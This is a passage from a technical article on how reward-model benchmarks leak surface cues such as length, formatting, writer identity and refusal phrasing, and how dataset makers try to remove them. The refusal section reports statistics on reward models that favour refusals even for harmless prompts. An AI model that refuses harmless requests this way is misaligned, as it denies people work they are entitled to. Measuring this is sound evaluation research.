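| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |

Every model in the table prefers bold text, but some prefer emojis while others penalize them. A single count of "formatting marks" would hide these differences, so a format baseline should count each kind of mark separately. OffsetBias-RM is FsfairX with further training against several other biases. It prefers bold text less strongly than FsfairX does, but prefers lists more strongly.

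Because margins don't count, these percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. ArmoRM's 98% therefore doesn't mean that bold text would outweigh a factual error. A test of that would need pairs in which format and correctness conflict, like the Hard pairs in RM-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues also showed how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every training pair containing lists from a set of about 70,000 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the version with a list 51.0% of the time. That figure rose to 77.5% when they added 0.7% more data, at most about 500 pairs, in which the preferred response had a list and the other was the same text without it. Adding the same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

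The researchers had removed all other examples of the format, so nothing in the training data conflicted with the added pairs. In ordinary data, conflicting pairs would offset some of the effect. Still, a batch of synthetic negatives with one consistent formatting fault could teach a reward model a preference, even if the batch is a tiny share of the training data.

### Refusals as a cue

In safety tests, the most visible cue is whether a response refuses, and a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that" will find most refusals. Because these tests are about whether to refuse, the cue becomes a shortcut only when a reward model favours or penalises refusals with too little regard for the prompt.

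RewardBench's Safety section can be used to check whether a reward model simply favors refusals, because it contains both prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered. In 490 of its 740 pairs, a model should decline the request, and the chosen response refuses. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and the chosen response answers it. A rule that always picks the refusal would get all of the first kind right and none of the second, which is 66% of the pairs overall if each counts equally.

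Lambert and colleagues found that some reward models did well on dangerous requests but poorly on harmless ones, while others did the reverse. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that can also score responses, got 93.0% right on the 100 pairs about dangerous requests but only 41.6% on the harmless prompts. UltraRM-13b, a reward model trained mainly for helpfulness, got 18.0% on the dangerous requests and 94.8% on the harmless prompts.

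The last column gives the difference in how often a model picks the refusal on each kind of prompt, which shows how much its choice depends on the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would have a difference near zero.

| Reward model | Picks refusal, dangerous requests | Picks refusal, harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 12.8% | 80 points |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 6.4% | 78 points |
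| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 58.4% | 35 points |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 5.2% | 13 points |

ArmoRM and Qwen have the same score on dangerous requests, so a benchmark with only such requests would rate them equally. Qwen's choices do depend somewhat on the prompt, since it picks the refusal less often when the request is harmless, but it still picks the refusal in more than half of the harmless pairs.

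A classifier that reads only responses can't solve the whole section, because a refusal is right for one prompt and wrong for another. But it could score close to 100% on the dangerous requests alone. Always picking the refusal scores 66% on the whole section, so 66% is a more informative baseline than 50%. Separate scores for the two kinds of prompt are even more informative.

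## Building wrong responses that carry fewer cues

When a baseline exposes a cue, benchmark makers can change how they produce the wrong responses or which pairs they keep. Every such change leaves some cues in place, and a careless one can replace a cue with its opposite.

### Sampling both responses from one model

A reward model can't use the writer's identity if the same model wrote both responses. The usual steps are:

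1. Sample several answers to each prompt from one model, with the same instructions every time.
2. Check each answer against a reference, unit tests or a rule.
3. Keep the prompts that have at least one right and one wrong answer, and pick one of each at random.

RM-Bench's code and maths pairs follow much the same pattern. The model makes the mistakes without being asked to, so the wording can't carry traces of a request for errors. But a model may still write differently when it is failing, for example by hedging, starting again halfway through or going on for longer, so these pairs need a length rule and a style classifier too. Checking only the final answer also lets through solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

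The method also favours prompts of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, then $N$ independent samples include both a right and a wrong answer with probability

$$1 - q^N - (1-q)^N.$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. The benchmark therefore rarely includes careless slips on easy problems.

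While building RewardBench 2's factuality subset, Malik and colleagues compared sets in which one model wrote all four responses to a prompt with sets drawn at random from a pool of models. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. On factual questions, then, having the same model write every response to a prompt seems to make little difference once many models supply both right and wrong answers.

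For another subset, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions, they took all four responses from one model. They did this to protect the labels, not to reduce cues. If the responses came from different models, a weak model might obey "answer without the letter u" while a strong model ignored it but wrote a far better answer, and people could disagree about which response should win.

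### Matching and rewriting

To match pairs on length and format, dataset makers look for a rejected response that is, say, within 10% of the chosen one's length and has the same kinds of formatting. If there isn't one, they drop the prompt. They can instead balance the set by length, as Singhal and colleagues did with their training data, but this can discard most of the pairs. If the chosen response is longer in 900 of 1,000 pairs, only 200 remain, 100 where it is longer and 100 where it is shorter.

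Both methods remove only cues that someone has measured, and on RLCD the reward model's scores still correlated with length after balancing. Matching can also make the wrong responses less typical of real mistakes.

To reduce cues in the wording, one model rewrites both responses without knowing which is right, under instructions to keep every claim. The makers must then check the labels again, because a model that restates "4 × 2 = £9" may well correct it to £8. Rewriting removes much of each writer's vocabulary and phrasing, but it can leave the length, the order of points and the choice of facts unchanged. The model has to rewrite both responses, or its own style can become a cue, as in RewardMATH.

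### Filtering and reversing

Another fix is to discard the pairs that a trivial baseline solves, but discarding all of them can reverse a cue and make it stronger. Suppose the longer response is right in 700 of 1,000 pairs. Discarding all 700 leaves 300 pairs in which the shorter response is always right, so always picking the shorter response scores 100%. Discarding only 400 of the 700, chosen at random, would leave 300 pairs of each kind, and always picking the longer or always picking the shorter response would score 50%.

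Some benchmarks reverse a cue on purpose, to catch models that rely on it. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, did this in LLMBar, the source of most of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs. They built its largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, in five steps:

1. They took an instruction from a public dataset and found the most similar instruction that still asked for something different.
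2. An early 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered the original instruction, which gave the chosen response.
3. The rejected response was the dataset's own answer to the similar instruction, written by ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model or a person.
4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the two responses in both orders. If most of the eight verdicts were right, the researchers discarded the pair.
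5. They examined the remaining pairs by hand, and corrected or dropped those without a clear right answer.

The wrong response is therefore usually the more polished one. In a second subset, GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. The third contains deliberately unhelpful answers from GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's attempts were either correct or obviously wrong, which suggests that errors requested from a model need filtering. The researchers wrote a fourth subset by hand. LLMBar also has 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data, which they filtered and edited but didn't make adversarial.

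These are scores that Lambert and colleagues reported on RewardBench's ordinary Chat section and on four of the LLMBar subsets:

| Reward model | Chat | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 96.9% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 98.0% | 80.0% | 31.3% | 23.9% | 28.3% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3% | 71.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 71.7% |

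With 134 pairs in Neighbor, a score of 31.3% is far below chance. The two Starling models usually rated the polished response higher, even though it answered a different question. The same tendency would have helped them in Chat, where the stronger model's answer is the right one.

Qwen has the opposite problem, with the lowest Chat score of the four and the highest score on Neighbor. A preference for plain or short answers would explain both scores and its 71.0% on the natural pairs, which would be surprisingly low if Qwen were good at checking whether a response fits the instruction. On Neighbor, always picking the weaker writer's response would score 100% without reading the instruction, so reversal alone rewards that shortcut just as the Chat section rewards its opposite. A test must contain equal numbers of both kinds of pair to remove the advantage of a fixed preference.

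### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025 as a successor to RewardBench, combines several of these repairs. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked that the prompts didn't overlap with 20 common tests of language models, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. The responses come from 20 language models, plus some that people wrote. In all but one subset, a reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones.

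| Subset | Prompts | Wrong responses | How the makers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | contain factual errors, natural or requested | two language models had to agree; spot checks by hand |
| Precise instructions | 160 | break a stated constraint | a program tested the constraint; people checked every item |
| Maths | 183 | reach a wrong answer | majority vote among sampled answers, a language-model grader, then every item by hand |
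| Safety | 450 | comply with a request they should decline | GPT-4o with a rubric for each category, then every item by hand |
| Focus | 495 | answer a slightly altered prompt | people checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | wrong answers to questions with several right ones | by hand |

Ties uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A strong but arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" therefore lowers its score.

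The construction leaves cues in at least two subsets. In Safety, the chosen response refuses and the three rejected ones comply, so a rule that picks the refusal should be right nearly every time. The model that wrote a response is also a cue, because most recent models correctly refuse these requests, and the makers had to get many of the rejected responses from models with weak safety training or by prompting other models to comply.

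In the Focus subset, the chosen response answers the real prompt and the rejected ones answer altered versions, as in LLMBar but without the filtering. Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting separated chosen from rejected responses in this subset.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% | 81.2 | 84.1 |
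| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to judge | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 42.5% | 62.8% | 93.3% | 96.2% | 74.1 | 73.1 |

Even the older Skywork model beats Gemini by 16 points on Focus, although it is 27 points behind in maths. Training data makes a large difference here too. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, the best one trained on Tülu preference data scored 71.3% on Focus and the best one trained on Skywork data scored 93.7%. On factuality, the Skywork data gave the lower score, 62.9% against 74.3%. The offsetbias pairs in the Skywork data include rejected answers to a slightly different question, so the models trained on that data may have been trained on pairs much like those in the test. They could have learned to check whether an answer is on topic, which is a real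 skill, or to recognise surface features of such rejected answers.

### How much harder the new benchmark is

Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Much of that drop comes from the format. For three reward models they trained from the same Tülu model, the third column estimates what the RewardBench score would be with three rejected responses instead of one. These estimates are not from their paper. They assume, as earlier for RewardMATH, that the scores of right and wrong responses are normally distributed with equal spread.

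| Training | RewardBench | Estimate with three rejected responses | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu and Skywork data, one pass | 85.9% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Tülu data, two passes | 78.5% | 59% | 60.0% |
| Tülu data, three passes at a high learning rate | 77.0% | 57% | 49.8% |

The extra rejected responses could account for between three-quarters and all of each fall. The estimate is rough because it treats all parts of each benchmark as equally hard, and Ties has its own scoring. Still, a fall of 20 points doesn't show that the new pairs contain fewer cues.

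The two benchmarks also rank reward models similarly. Across 17 models that the makers trained, the correlation between the two scores was 0.97, although three of these were deliberately or unusually bad models that widen the range of scores. The agreement was weaker for other developers' public models, which the makers see as a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

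### Making every response right for some prompt

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, vary style in a way that cancels every cue in the responses themselves. They describe style on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels. They then build each of the benchmark's 1,097 items as follows:

1. They pick four style profiles that are at least eight steps apart, adding up the differences over the five scales.
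2. Models from a pool of seven write a response to the same prompt in each style.
3. A model reads all four responses and writes a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that response is the best choice.
4. Models write two paraphrases of each new prompt.

In one item, a terse, very formal definition of armed robbery is right for someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation is right for someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. Each response is labeled chosen for its own prompt and rejected for the other three prompts.

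A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would pick the same response for all four prompts and be right for one of them, an accuracy of 25%. It would also win exactly half of the pairs. This holds for length, formatting, the writer's identity and any cue nobody has thought of. Verbose responses in RMGAP average 1,117 tokens and terse ones 528, but a length-only rule still can't beat chance.

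The relation between prompt and response can still carry cues. The model that wrote the prompts had seen the responses and may have reused their words, so a script that counts shared words would be a useful baseline. RMGAP measures whether a reward model adapts to the style a user needs, not whether it notices mistakes. The same layout could test for that if each response were the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. For example, "366 days" is right for a leap year and wrong for an ordinary year, and "365 days" is the reverse.

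Zhou and Li tested 24 models and scoring methods. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%, and picked the right response out of four 49.2% of the time. RM-Mistral-7B, which scores 96.9% on RewardBench's Chat pairs, picked the right response in 50.0% of pairs and 25.2% of sets of four.

A model with a fixed preference for one style would produce those scores, but it would also rank the responses in the same order when someone paraphrased the prompt. RM-Mistral-7B kept the same order in only 0.6% of cases, close to the 0.2% expected from random orderings. On this test its scores look more like noise than a style preference, and the researchers may have run it incorrectly.

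The labels may also limit the scores. Two language models reviewed the responses and prompts, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected 20% of the items. When a prompt only hints at the desired style, two of the four responses could be reasonable.

### Counselling, medicine and law

In specialist fields, finding a natural mistake requires someone who could have answered the question. Reusing an expert's existing answer as the chosen response takes less work, but the chosen and rejected responses then have different writers, which again gives the reward model a cue. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs in which experts wrote 91% of the chosen answers and several models supplied the rejected ones. A classifier that could recognise human writing, and guessed on the remaining pairs, would score about 95%.

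*PrivMedChat* (2026) describes training data for a medical reward model in which a physician's answer is the chosen response and a small Llama model, told to act as a non-expert, writes the rejected one. An optional filter scores each answer on length, density of medical terms and signs of refusal, and keeps only the pairs in which the physician's answer scores clearly higher. This is the opposite of removing the pairs a trivial baseline can solve, and a reward model trained on the filtered pairs could learn to count medical terms.

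The counselling benchmark *PRMB* also pairs a counsellor's reply with a model's, but builds the pairs more carefully. Ten language models wrote the rejected replies, and each reply has a subtle fault taken from a list of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients have reported, such as being judged by their therapist. *PRMB* discarded replies of extreme length and spread the rejected replies across all ten models.

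Three licensed practitioners checked the ranking on 200 of the 6,948 pairs. Their majority vote agreed with it in 96% of those pairs, so the labels look sound. But one response in each pair still comes from the source cases, and the other from a request for faults. Some of the source cases are synthetic, so the pairs don't always contrast human writing with machine writing.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses natural mistakes in law. About 30 language models answered legal questions in Chinese, and annotators with legal training wrote a scoring guide for each question from a reference answer. Fixed rules or a language model scored the answers against the guide. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, had a person check every pair, and kept the 1,331 pairs where the person agreed with the automatic score. Agreement was only around 80% in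 a second, blind check, though this covered just 5% of the pairs, or fewer than 70.

The makers didn't match the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen ones are 33% longer on average. The main results don't include a rule that judges answers by length alone, but the length gap varies across the five kinds of task, which allows a rough test. The last two columns show the average published accuracy of the six trained reward models that give a numerical score and of the five best prompted models.

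| Task | Chosen longer by | Six trained reward models | Five best prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3% | 65% | 91% |
| Understanding | 18% | 67% | 77% |
| Analysis | 48% | 75% | 86% |
| Decision | 88% | 73% | 81% |
| Writing | 14% | 65% | 82% |

The trained reward models do best on the two kinds of task with the largest length gaps, while the prompted models do best on knowledge questions, where the lengths are nearly equal. A length preference in the trained models would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of legal knowledge, since these models are small and knowledge questions would expose that lack most. Measuring accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is shorter would help separate the two explanations.

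An expert's preference isn't always a check for errors either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 blind comparisons that clinicians made between medical answers, which they also rated for safety and other qualities. It concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. A medical benchmark that tests for dangerous mistakes therefore needs experts to mark the mistakes as well as choose the answer they prefer.

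### Harder pairs and wrong labels

Filtering for difficulty tends to concentrate labelling mistakes. Suppose the makers have 1,000 candidate pairs, 50 of them with swapped labels, and a language-model judge that picks the better response 90% of the time. They keep only the pairs where the judge's choice differs from the label.

| | Judge agrees with label (discard) | Judge disagrees (keep) |
|---|---|---|
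| Label is right | 855 | 95 |
| Label is wrong | 5 | 45 |

Of the 140 pairs they keep, 45 have the wrong label, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 32% and a perfect reward model would score 68%. If people then checked these pairs and caught nine in ten of the wrong labels, the error rate would fall back to about 5%. This is why the manual step in LLMBar matters. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of its pairs, so label errors can't explain scores as low as 31%.

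RewardBench 2 filters its factuality subset the opposite way, discarding items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. This should remove many bad labels but also many hard questions. Any mistake the two models share stays in the labels.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score suggests that the labels are still unreliable. Its judgments had matched the label on every item the makers kept, but it scored only 73.3% on the same subset when they tested it as a reward model. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, since they first asked it for the most accurate response and later for the best one or a rating. Even so, judgments that change this often with the prompt are a weak basis for labels.

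Filtering against a particular model also makes the benchmark unfair to that model. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of 1,000 pairs and make unrelated mistakes. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 200 pairs that the first judge gets wrong, the first judge scores 0% on them and the second scores 80%, although the two are equally good. A model closely related to the first judge would share many of its mistakes and also score badly.

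Zeng and colleagues filtered LLMBar's adversarial pairs against ChatGPT, and judges based on ChatGPT scored below chance on them. Judges based on Llama 2 Chat and Falcon, which played no part in the filtering, also scored below chance, so the pairs don't only expose weaknesses specific to ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored 73% with a simple prompt.

A length rule is a safer filter than a capable judge because it doesn't use content, so it is much worse at singling out bad labels. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 70% of the same 1,000 pairs, whether or not the label is right. Discarding solved pairs at random until the rule scores 50% leaves 640 pairs, about 42 of them mislabelled. The share of mislabelled pairs rises only from 5% to 6.6%, but pairs with other cues or obvious mistakes remain just as easy.
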